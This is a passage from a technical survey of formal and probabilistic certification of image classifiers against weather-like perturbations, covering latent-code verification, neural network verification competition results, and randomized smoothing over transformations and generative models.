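Yang and colleagues compared their arcs with sequences of images that change gradually. They embedded each image, fitted an arc through the embeddings, and measured the share of the fitted arc on which the original label held. They then compared this share with the share on the arc derived from captions. If a label holds on 70% of one arc and 77% of the other, the discrepancy is 7 percentage points. As a baseline, they used ExactLine on a cross-fade between the first and last images.

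For three image collections, of pets, flowers and food, the researchers generated the sequences with multimodal AI models and removed those with obvious faults. Average discrepancies were 0 to 9.6 points for the caption method and 8.4 to 19.3 for the cross-fade. A variant that takes the end of the arc from a reference image did better than the caption method in nearly every case, and its largest average discrepancy was 7.5 points.

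They also assembled sequences from eight collections of real images. Changes in illumination are the closest of these tests to weather.

| Collection | Cross-fade | Captions | Reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Food (Food101) | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Human actions (UCF101) | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.9 |

Discrepancies in this table are in percentage points. On two of the three collections, captions were barely better than a cross-fade. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because both arcs score perfectly if the label never changes on either. With captions, the discrepancy was 26.8 points for aircraft seen from different viewpoints. For aircraft against different backgrounds, captions did slightly worse than the cross-fade (14.9 points against 13.0).

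The real sequences also depend on the model. CLIP ranked clusters of images by how well they matched each caption, and a researcher selected and ordered images from the best matches. The test was therefore less likely to include images that CLIP matches poorly to "dark" or "foggy", and those might be the images where its arc is wrong.

A separate experiment tested the assumption about cosine similarity. The researchers took 20 pairs of classes from each of four datasets and, for each pair, computed the direction from the average embedding of one class to that of the other. When they sorted new images by their position along this direction, the share belonging to the second class rose steadily. This supports using similarity to tell two classes apart, but it doesn't show that distance along the direction is proportional to the amount of a property, or that images of heavy snow lie farther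 along than images of light snow.

The wording of the captions also matters. Yang and colleagues found that synonyms and small changes to the template left caption embeddings close together, while alternative class names, such as scientific ones, moved them further. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested several versions of CLIP on video search and found that minor changes to a query could greatly change the ranking of the results. Even captions that are close together can define planes with different crossing points, so it is worth repeating the calculation with several phrasings. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for safety-critical use.

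### How much of the weather lies on one path

Snowfall can become heavier while the wind changes, the flakes get larger and snow settles on the sign. A path makes all of these changes depend on one number. Robey and colleagues' model uses up to eight numbers for the weather. Setting each of the eight to one of its two extremes gives 256 combinations, and a straight line can pass through at most two of them. A proof along that line doesn't cover the remaining combinations, of which there are at least 254, even if the generator is perfect.

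In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) took 100 handwritten digits and drew a line in pixel space from each clear image to a version with artificial fog. Their network labelled 96.5% of clear test digits correctly but only 20.0% of the foggy images at the ends of the lines. Cutting all the lines into pieces took one second and left 16,024 points to check. They then solved for the smallest change to one layer's weights that made the network classify all those points correctly, and therefore every point on the 100 lines.

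The repaired network classified 65.5% of 10,000 other foggy digits correctly, up from 19.5% before the repair. It still misread about a third of them, even though it had been proved correct along every line in the specification. The new images differed in both the digit and the pattern of the fog, so the experiment doesn't separate the limits of certifying along a line from the usual limit that a certificate covers only the images it was made for.

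The certifier also decides where the path ends. In the two-pixel example, stopping at s = 0.4 gives a full certificate, while continuing to s = 0.5 gives a counterexample. An outsider could judge such a limit if it were given as visibility in metres, but latent codes and angles between captions have no natural unit. Yang and colleagues note that no objective scale exists for how strong a property is, so they take the end of the arc from a caption or a reference image. Their figure of 0.77 for the gyoza is a fraction of the way to one particular caption.

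Two certifiers who agree on both endpoints may still choose different paths between them. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* obtains smoother and more realistic sequences from StyleGAN2 by following a curve instead of a straight line. The curve is short, as measured by a third network trained to resist small changes to its input. A verifier could approximate such a curve with a chain of short line segments and analyze each segment exactly. The choice of path would then depend on the third network's measure of similarity, and the proof would still cover only one path.

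Checking more paths helps to find errors, but no finite number of lines fills even a two-dimensional region. Proofs over many latent dimensions are much harder to obtain and need other methods. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to prove that, within a region of CLIP's embedding space, one concept always matches the images more strongly than another. Each region was centered on the average image of a class. The attempt failed, although the violations were fairly small in the smaller regions.

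## Certificates over a region of a generator's latent codes

Wu and colleagues tried to prove what no single path can show, that a classifier is right on every image that a learned variation model produces within a whole region of its latent codes. They used Wong and Kolter's type of generator, with a code of eight numbers. Their specification is

for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, f(G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·z)) = y.

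As before, μ(x) and σ(x) come from the prior network, and δ sets the size of the region in units of σ(x). A proof of this specification holds with certainty, unlike Wong and Kolter's certificates from randomized smoothing.

Once x is fixed, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants, so the verifier can treat the generator and classifier as one network whose only free inputs are the eight entries of z. In the fog experiments, these inputs feed 4,096 ReLUs, whose outputs determine the 3,072 colour values of a 32×32-pixel image. The image goes to a classifier with two small convolutional layers and 25 further neurons.

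The region is centered on z = 0, which represents a typical altered version of the photograph rather than the clear original, because the prior network learned from altered images. A certificate for a small δ therefore covers variations on a typical fog and may leave out both the clear view and the thickest fog. The haze certificates in *DeepCert* instead cover the range from clear air to a stated density. Wu and colleagues require the condition on the inputs to be linear, which rules out an exact Euclidean ball. The condition ‖z‖ ≤ δ therefore presumably means that each of the eight numbers in z lies between −δ and δ.

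### Why the last layer causes trouble

Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids. The sigmoid function,

ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ),

turns any number v into a value between 0 and 1, which suits a pixel. A generator needs one sigmoid for every value in the image. That makes 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 784 for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose grey images are 28 pixels square.

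A verifier can treat a ReLU exactly by splitting it into two linear cases, but a sigmoid curves everywhere, so no finite number of linear cases represents it exactly. Earlier work on verifying generators, including that of Mirman and colleagues, avoided this problem by assuming piecewise-linear generators. Verifiers that accepted sigmoids enclosed each curve between two straight lines and could not tighten those lines if the proof failed.

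The remedy is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a general technique from program verification. The verifier begins with loose bounds on every sigmoid and tightens them only where a failed proof shows they matter. Wu and colleagues used Marabou to search for counterexamples within the current bounds.

For example, suppose the input v to a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4 over the whole region of codes, so that the output pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.982. The curve bends downwards over this range, so the line joining its two ends, 0.5 + 0.1205v, lies below it and serves as the lower bound. A tangent serves as the upper bound.

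1. Marabou returns a counterexample in which v = 2 and the pixel has the value 0.75. The bounds allow this, since the lower line is at 0.741 there.
2. The algorithm computes the true value, ρ(2) = 0.881. The generator cannot produce 0.75 from v = 2, so the counterexample is spurious.
3. The algorithm adds a lower bound with two straight pieces that meet on the curve at v = 2. The first piece is 0.5 + 0.190v, for v up to 2, and the other is 0.881 + 0.051(v − 2), for larger v. The value 0.75 is now impossible at v = 2.
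4. Marabou searches again with the extra bound in place.

The new bound also raises the lowest allowed value at other points. At v = 1 it rises from 0.62 to 0.69, where the true value is 0.73, and at v = 3 it rises from 0.86 to 0.93, where the true value is 0.95. Before the refinement, the bounds allowed the pixel at v = 2 to fall 0.14 below its true value, or about 36 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Bounds can be this loose for thousands of pixels at once.

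The loop ends when Marabou either finds no counterexample within the bounds, which proves the specification, or finds one in which every sigmoid has its true value, which refutes it. Wu and colleagues prove that two straight pieces can always exclude a spurious value without cutting off any part of the curve. They give slopes for five cases, depending on where the point lies relative to the sigmoid's inflection point. In some cases a single tangent line is enough. The procedure is sound, and each round removes at least the latest spurious counterexample, but it may time out before reaching an answer.

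Each two-piece bound may force Marabou to split the problem again, so adding too many slows the search. Wu and colleagues allow at most 30 new bounds after the first failure and double the limit in each later round. They also tried giving every sigmoid two- or three-piece bounds from the start. For five of the six generator-classifier pairs on digits, this certified smaller regions than keeping the original straight lines.

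### How large a region the proofs cover

To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues raised δ in steps of 0.02 and recorded the largest value each method could certify within 20 minutes. They used the first 100 correctly classified test images for each pair of generator and classifier. The simplest method only computed bounds. The second added branch-and-bound, with each sigmoid replaced by its two lines, and the full method also added refinement. The table gives the range of average results across the pairs.

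| Perturbation | Bounds only | With branch-and-bound | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, MNIST (six pairs) | 0.080–0.104 | 0.106–0.139 | 0.118–0.157 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 (four pairs) | 0.120–0.219 | 0.154–0.273 | 0.172–0.287 |

Refinement enlarged the certified δ for every pair, by about 5% to 13% over branch-and-bound alone. The average gain was always smaller than one step of the search and smaller than the variation between images. The proofs also took longer, averaging 58 to 192 seconds instead of 8 to 76.

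The technique helped more on some ordinary classifiers with sigmoid activations. Wu and colleagues combined it with PRIMA, which computes tighter initial bounds by treating neurons in groups, and tested the combination against pixel noise. The number of certified images rose from 57 to 96 on a nine-layer network and by 7 to 13 on three other networks.

They then ran the full method on more kinds of perturbation, with one generator and one classifier for each dataset. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they certified.

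| Perturbation | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Scale, MNIST | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear, MNIST | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation, MNIST | 51 | 11 | 1 |

Fog was the hardest of the four perturbations on photographs, and its average running time rose from 34 seconds at δ = 0.1 to 256 seconds at δ = 0.5. These figures include only proofs. At δ = 0.5, the verifier certified 11 images. Each of the other 89 may have a genuine counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time, so the classifier does not necessarily fail on all of them.

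It is hard to tell how much the weather changes for a given δ. Wu and colleagues point out that σ(x) differs between images and between generators, so δ = 0.2 may represent a large change in one case and a small one in another. The rows of the table are therefore also hard to compare.

One way to judge the size of a region is by the share of the model's own random codes that fall inside it. If the region is a box and all eight numbers in the code affect the image, a box with δ = 0.5 contains about one in 2,000 of the codes drawn from the prior network's distribution, and a box with δ = 0.1 contains fewer than two in a billion. Some of these numbers may not affect the decoder's output, however. If only one of the eight affected the fog, the shares would be 38% and 8%, so most of the fog that the model can generate would still lie outside the certified region.

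Wong and Kolter choose a radius using the codes of held-out pairs. The same method would show whether δ = 0.5 is large enough to include the fog in the training data. Their radius of 10.2 is for a different model, so it is not directly comparable to 0.5.

### Fog from a program

Software produced all of these perturbations, including the fog, although Wu and colleagues describe them as real-world distribution shifts. They adapted the code that makes the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C and applied it to clean images at random strengths. Rotations, for example, ranged from −60 to 60 degrees.

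Brightness, contrast and many kinds of blur don't need a learned model, because a verifier can use a formula directly. Brückner and Lomuscio's proofs for blur also covered a classifier with 11.7 million parameters, while the CIFAR-10 classifier used for the table above has about 5,000.

The experiments show that a verifier can propagate a region of codes through a learned decoder and then a classifier, and return a proof about every image the decoder produces from that region. But the experiments used unusually favourable data, because a program can generate as many exact pairs as the training needs.

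### Accuracy and certified robustness can disagree

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training a digit classifier: ordinary training, robust training against pixel noise, training on the outputs of a learned shear model, and invariant risk minimization, a method for learning features that predict the label equally well in several training environments. They measured accuracy on clean digits and on digits altered by the shear model. For each classifier, they then tried to certify the first 500 images it labelled correctly. All figures are percentages.

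| Training | Clean digits | Sheared digits | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Against pixel noise | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| On outputs of a shear model | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

Invariant risk minimization and training against noise gave almost the same accuracy on sheared digits, and almost the same certified share at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.1, however, the certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%, respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on altered images is a poor substitute for verification.

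The gap may overstate the difference in actual robustness, because some classifiers are harder to verify than others and the figures do not separate timeouts from counterexamples. Smaller gaps in the table are even less reliable. Ordinary training scored 62.4% here but 76% in the earlier table, with the same δ and network design, so the choice of images or the training run can shift the result by more than ten points.

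Training on the outputs of a shear model worked best by a wide margin, unsurprisingly, because only this method used information about the kind of change to expect. The result is evidence that training on a perturbation makes a classifier easier to certify against it.

### Generators in the verification competition

The developers of Marabou turned the shear experiment into a set of problems for the annual verification competition. Each problem joins a small generator to a digit classifier, and the verifier has to show that the classifier is right for every code in a given region. Researchers at Stony Brook University contributed another set, based on a conditional GAN. Its generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the generated image. The verifier has to prove that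 the estimate stays close to the requested distance while all five inputs vary over small ranges.

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report the verifiers' results on both sets in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Each cell gives the number of proofs followed by the number of counterexamples.

| Verifier | Shear (72 problems) | Conditional GAN (21 problems) |
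|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 67 + 5 | 8 + 13 |
| PyRAT | 66 + 5 | 8 + 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 66 + 5 | 3 + 11 |
| Marabou | 55 + 5 | 0 + 13 |
| nnenum | not entered | 6 + 11 |
| NNV | 0 + 4 | 3 + 11 |

About a year after Wu and colleagues published their method, α,β-CROWN solved every problem in both sets. It runs its bound calculations on graphics processors, and in 2023 its developers extended branch-and-bound from ReLUs to other nonlinear functions. For a sigmoid, the verifier can split the range of the input. If it splits the range from 0 to 4 at v = 2, the lines joining the ends of the curve on each half are the same two pieces that refinement added in the earlier example. Splitting also tightens the upper bounds, and the verifier can choose where to split without a spurious counterexample.

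The conditional GAN problems test whether a generator and the network that takes its images as input are consistent about distance. Solving them does not certify a classifier under changing weather. More than half of the problems have a counterexample, and the inconsistency could come from an error in either network.

Both sets have stayed in the main track since then. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a new rule that a set is included in the main track only if at least half of the teams vote for it. Both sets passed that vote in 2024. They passed again in 2025, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports, and in the 2026 edition, which Ladner and colleagues describe. α,β-CROWN won overall in all three years,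 and second place went to PyRAT in 2024, NeuralSAT in 2025 and Vibecheck in 2026.

The problems have hardly grown in size or number. In all four years, the listed networks had between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters in the shear set and between 500,000 and 68 million in the conditional GAN set. The 2026 edition still had 72 shear problems and 21 conditional GAN problems. One verifier had already solved them all in 2023, so the later competitions could show other tools catching up but not how large a weather model the best tool could handle.

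The 2026 competition introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the language for writing specifications. The old version could not describe a property involving several networks, so designers had to merge the generator and the classifier into one file. Version 2.0 allows a specification to declare several networks and use nonlinear operations. A certifier could therefore state directly that the classifier must give the same answer for the original photograph and for every version of it that the generator makes.

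### What limits the size

Even for a network with 68 million parameters, the number of inputs affects the difficulty of a proof at least as much as the network's size. A verifier can cut the range of each input into smaller parts and check every combination separately. Cutting five ranges into ten parts each gives 100,000 combinations, which may be manageable. Doing the same with the eight numbers in Wu and colleagues' codes gives 100 million. For the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, even cutting each range in half gives so many combinations that the count has more than 900 digits. A learned model therefore makes verification easier in one respect, because it replaces thousands of pixel values with a short code.

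The size of the region also affects how hard verification is. In Brix and colleagues' 2023 report, α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these problems let only a single pixel change, so most neurons presumably stayed in one linear piece. A snow generator changes nearly every pixel, so many more neurons can switch between pieces.

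When every pixel may change, a verifier can run out of time on the classifier alone. On the CIFAR-10 network trained for noise of radius 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of the test images. Ladner and colleagues report that on a wider, slightly more accurate version of the network, this share rose to 14.33% and the certified share fell. A learned weather model placed before the classifier would add more neurons to verify.

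### Attention, normalisation and diffusion

Modern image generators also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs and sigmoids. The most important is attention, the central operation of a transformer, which lets each part of an image use information from other parts. It multiplies values computed from the input by one another, then applies softmax, which turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

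The multiplication alone can loosen the bounds. If both factors equal z, which lies between −1 and 1, their product z² lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the factors as unrelated, so it allows any value from −1 to 1. Softmax then adds exponentials and a division.

Some verifiers can handle these operations on small networks. Since 2023, the competition has included 200 noise problems for two vision transformers. The networks have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and each colour value may change by one step in 255. α,β-CROWN proved 79 of the 200 problems in 2023. The designers had removed problems that a simple method could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample, so this share understates how often a proof is possible.

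Marabou reported proofs for all 200, but these results are unreliable. The α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's method for these networks could mark a specification as proved even when a counterexample existed. Brix and colleagues trace the fault to how an external optimisation program handled the problem.

Some of the conditional GAN networks also use vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN solved every problem in the conditional GAN set. The published totals do not separate the transformer networks from the others, so it is unclear whether α,β-CROWN found proofs or counterexamples for them. These networks have only five inputs, so verifying them is a different problem from verifying a transformer whose input is a whole noisy image.

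Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation is easy to verify because, after training, it multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. Layer normalisation, which transformers normally use, divides by the standard deviation of the values the current input produces. If a layer contains two values, v and −v, with v positive, their standard deviation is v, so the first output is always 1. When v ranges from 0.1 to 1, interval arithmetic can only place that output between 0.1 and 10. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation to make the problems easier.

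Support for these operations still varies between tools. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT can analyse transformers, according to their developers. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends the verifier NNV to video, three-dimensional scans and networks that operate on graphs. Its list of supported layers includes batch normalisation but neither attention nor layer normalisation. For networks too large to analyse exactly, NNV3 offers a sampling method that only requires running the network, but gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

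Diffusion models combine all these difficulties. They often contain attention and normalisation layers, their repeated steps loosen the bounds further, and they start from far too many random numbers for a verifier to divide into boxes. The weather editor in *RealWeather* is also about thirty times as large as the largest conditional GAN network. None of the scored problems in the competitions from 2023 to 2026 involves a diffusion model.

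A certifier could instead train a small generator to imitate the diffusion model and verify the generator, much as a small network replaced a blur formula for the wildfire detector. But snow is much harder to imitate than blur, and a small generator would probably lose much of the detail that makes the diffusion model's images convincing.

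## Certificates by random sampling of conditions

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many randomly altered copies of an input and counts how often each answer occurs. It works with networks of any size because it does not analyse their layers. However, the certificate holds only at a stated confidence, and it applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network.

### A majority vote under noise

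Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f returns most often when random noise alters x. The noise adds to each colour value an independent number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance

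R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal number is below v, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ. The two distributions overlap, so f cannot be right on most of one and wrong on most of the other unless δ is large. The worst possible f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For this f, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

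For a large network, p_A has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network classifies 97,900 of the 100,000 copies as "stop sign". A standard statistical bound then puts p_A at 0.9775 or more with 99.9% confidence, so R = 0.5 × 2.00 = 1.0. If the bound on p_A is one half or less, the method abstains. The 0.1% risk applies to each image separately, so about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

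The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks with attention and layer normalisation. Cohen and colleagues certified a ResNet-50 classifier on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other method had managed at the time. At a radius of 0.5, they correctly classified and certified 49% of the test images, taking 110 seconds per image. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the share to 56%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still ranks smoothing as the leading way to certify large networks, but lists as a drawback the tens or hundreds of thousands of runs it needs per input.

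The number of runs also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the bound on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A larger σ extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

These radii are far too small to cover changes in weather. A change of length 1.0, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by less than 1/255. A light haze that raises every value by 0.08 is a change of length 31. At a radius of 3, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images.

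### Noise on the conditions

The remedy is to randomise the condition instead of the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) takes the majority vote over versions of the photograph with random brightness, contrast or blur. If the brightness shift has a standard deviation of 0.2 and p_A is again at least 0.9775, the vote is certified for all shifts up to 0.4. A shift of 0.4 moves an ImageNet photograph a distance of 155 in pixel space, but the radius here measures only the brightness shift.

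This works only if two changes in a row are equivalent to a single change of the same kind. The incoming image has already undergone one change, and the vote applies a second, random one, so without this property the two clouds would not be comparable. Li and colleagues call transformations with this property resolvable.

- Brightness shifts add up: 0.1 followed by 0.2 is a shift of 0.3.
- Gaussian blur also adds up, if the variance of the blur kernel measures its strength.
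- Brightness and contrast together turn x into eᵏ(x + b). Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives the same formula with k = k₁ + k₂ and b = b₁ + b₂e^(−k₁). This is not a plain sum, so the certificate needs a corrected condition.

The strength of a blur cannot be negative, so Li and colleagues draw it from distributions over positive numbers. An exponential distribution gives larger certified radii than the usual normal distribution.

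The rule for brightness fails in real cameras once pixels saturate. If a pixel value of 0.9 is brightened by 0.3, the camera records it as 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Neither the *TSS* formula nor Elboher and colleagues' formula accounts for this, so the *TSS* proof does not strictly cover overexposed photographs.

In the fog equation, adding fog of density β₁ and then fog of density β₂, with the same atmospheric light and distances, has the same effect as adding a single fog of density β₁ + β₂, because the transmissions multiply. Smoothing could therefore certify a classifier against a range of fog densities, given the distance to every pixel. Li and colleagues do not certify robustness to fog, but their method would apply.

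Rotations of a digital image don't add up exactly. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once, because each turn interpolates between pixels. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the photograph to many fixed angles and certify each result against ordinary pixel noise. They then bound how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest of these rotated images. If that distance is smaller than every certified radius, the whole range of angles is certified. The bound combines measurements at further angles with a proven limit on how fast the image can change as it rotates, so it also holds for unmeasured angles. On ImageNet, the method certified 30.4% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

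A snow generator with a one-number code could be certified in the same way, but someone would first have to prove how fast its images can change as the code varies. With an eight-number code, the fixed points would have to cover an eight-dimensional region.

### A network in place of the formula

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, extend smoothing to transformations that do not combine neatly, such as defocus blur and pixelation. They train a network to imitate the transformation in the form

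τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where θ is the strength. F₁ encodes the strength, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the altered image. A change of strength thus becomes a shift of the code. The match is still imperfect, because encoding the altered image again does not return exactly the shifted code. To cover the mismatch, Hao and colleagues add a second kind of noise directly to the code. With noise of σ₁ on the strength and σ₂ on the code, the radius is

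R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2M), where M is the maximum of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

D measures how much the re-encoded image's response to a change of strength differs from a plain shift. If D = 0, the formula reduces to Cohen and colleagues'. Suppose σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and D is at most 0.3. Then M = √(16 + 9) = 5, and a vote with p_A = 0.977 gives a radius of 0.4, compared with 0.5 if D were 0. M must be the true maximum over all strengths in the range, because a numerical search that misses the worst case would overstate the radius.

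This radius applies to the imitation. Hao and colleagues prove that the radius for the real transformation is at least R(1 − Aε), where ε is an upper limit on the Euclidean distance between the imitated and the real image, and A depends on the imitating network but not on the classifier. They report that their results include this correction and that its effect is negligible in practice. The theorem assumes that ε is known, but the paper's main text gives neither its value nor a way to prove that the limit holds.

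Comparing the imitation with the real transformation on a sample of photographs and strengths gives only the largest error in that sample, which may be smaller than the largest error overall. For blur or pixelation, a program computes the true result, so a researcher could measure the error at many strengths and bound it between them, as Li and colleagues do for rotation. Without such a bound, the certificate is a high-confidence proof about the imitation but only an estimate for the real transformation. The correction for this error can also be large. The error of Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 model corresponds to a distance of about 4 per image, which would cancel the whole radius unless A were below 0.25.

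The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images certified, each row for one fixed range of strengths.

| Transformation | *TSS* | *GSmooth* |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast, up to 0.4 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Rotation, up to 10° | 70.6 | 65.6 |
| Pixelation | – | 45.3 |
| Zoom blur | – | 44.6 |
| Defocus blur | – | 25.0 |

*GSmooth* does slightly worse than *TSS* on rotation, for which *TSS* has a more specialised bound, but it covers transformations that *TSS* does not. In attacks on seven of the transformations, accuracy never fell below the certified accuracy. Hao and colleagues illustrate their idea with a picture of increasing snow, but their experiments do not certify robustness to any kind of weather.

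### Random codes for a learned model

Wong and Kolter apply smoothing to a learned variation model with almost no change to the algorithm. They draw random codes around the centre of the learned perturbation set, use the generator G to turn each code into an image, and count the classifier's predictions. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function, including the generator and classifier combined. The certified radius is then a distance between codes.

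Smoothing only runs the generator, so it could in principle use one of the large diffusion models that verifiers cannot handle. However, generating 100,000 images at one second each would take about 28 hours. The certifier would also need a short vector that controls the weather in the generated images.

For the 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 10,000 votes per image and 99.9% confidence. All figures except σ are percentages.

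| Noise σ | Clean images | Corrupted images | Certified, ε = 2.7 | Certified, ε = 3.9 | Certified, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

With 10,000 votes, the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ. Wong and Kolter chose each σ so that this limit equals one of the three radii, which is why the first two rows contain zeros. To be certified at the limit, an image needs a unanimous vote. About a third of the images got one at σ = 0.84, and none did at σ = 3.19. The 86.7% certified in the last row exactly equals the accuracy on clean images, so it may be a misprint.

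None of these certificates covers snow, frost or fog, which lie more than 5 units from the centre of the learned set. Of the three radii, only 10.2 is large enough to include them, and Wong and Kolter certified nothing at that radius.

Wong and Kolter suspect that the random codes lie too far out. They put the typical length of a code at 23, close to the edge of the learned set at 28, but that figure fits σ = 1. The code has about 500 numbers, so the typical length of the noise is σ√500, or 71 for σ = 3.19. Most votes would then concern images that the generator was not trained to produce. Keeping the typical code inside the set would require a σ of at most 1.25, which limits the radius to 4 and again excludes the weather. Codes with fewer numbers suit smoothing much better. With eight numbers, as in Wu and colleagues' generators, the typical length is only 2.8σ, less than the largest certifiable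 radius.

The lighting experiment is closer to real conditions because the generator learned from photographs of real scenes. The network again labels the material shown in each pixel. With σ = 6.90, it labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting, compared with 41.7% for the network trained on worst-case outputs of G. At a radius of 7.35, which covers half of the lightings in the data, 12.4% of pixels were certified as correct. Wong and Kolter present this as a non-trivial guarantee for half of real lighting changes, but strictly it applies to the generator's version of those changes. The noise has a typical length of 110 in a set of radius 17, and noise this strong may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

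Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use latent smoothing to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts attributes that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the class from them. On generated images of birds, the ResNet-50 generally had higher accuracy under smoothing and larger certified radii. On an easier dataset with ten classes, both classifiers scored 100% and their radii were nearly identical.

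Zhang and colleagues also smoothed over concepts by randomly switching attributes on and off in the generator. The resulting certificate gives the number of attributes that can change without altering the answer. This method could certify robustness to fog if the generator had a switch for it, although a switch cannot represent how thick the fog is.

The study used only generated images that both classifiers labeled the same way, and it treated that label as correct. Unlike a photograph, each of these images comes with a known latent code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for real images. The certified regions are also small. With 1,000 votes and σ of at most 0.3, the radius cannot exceed about 0.75. StyleGAN, which generated the bird images, normally uses latent codes of 512 numbers with a typical Euclidean length of 23.

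Voting over generated images can be useful even without a certificate. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies it to radar images and reports that, for the same number of votes, it is more accurate under attack than voting over images with pixel noise, though it requires more computation.

### From the foggy image back to the clear one

Wong and Kolter's smoothed classifier needs two inputs, the original photograph x and a code u for the weather. It returns the majority vote over G(x, u + noise). A camera in fog supplies only the foggy image, not x or u, and a system that already had x would not need to classify the foggy image. Passing the foggy image to G in place of x would add more fog, and the certificate does not cover the resulting vote.

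Wu and colleagues' certificates avoid part of this problem, because their classifier takes the foggy image as input and can run without x. But each proof still starts from a photograph the certifier already had, so it does not show that a newly arrived foggy image gets the same answer as the clear scene would have.

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) distinguishes a distributional guarantee, which comes from tests on a collection of images and describes what to expect on average from similar ones, from an individual guarantee, which covers the specific image received. An individual guarantee is easy to obtain for pixel noise. If the received image x′ lies within a distance r of the original x, then x lies within r of x′, so a certificate of radius r around x′ also covers x. The same argument works for brightness shifts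 as long as no pixel saturates, because a shift of −b undoes a shift of b.

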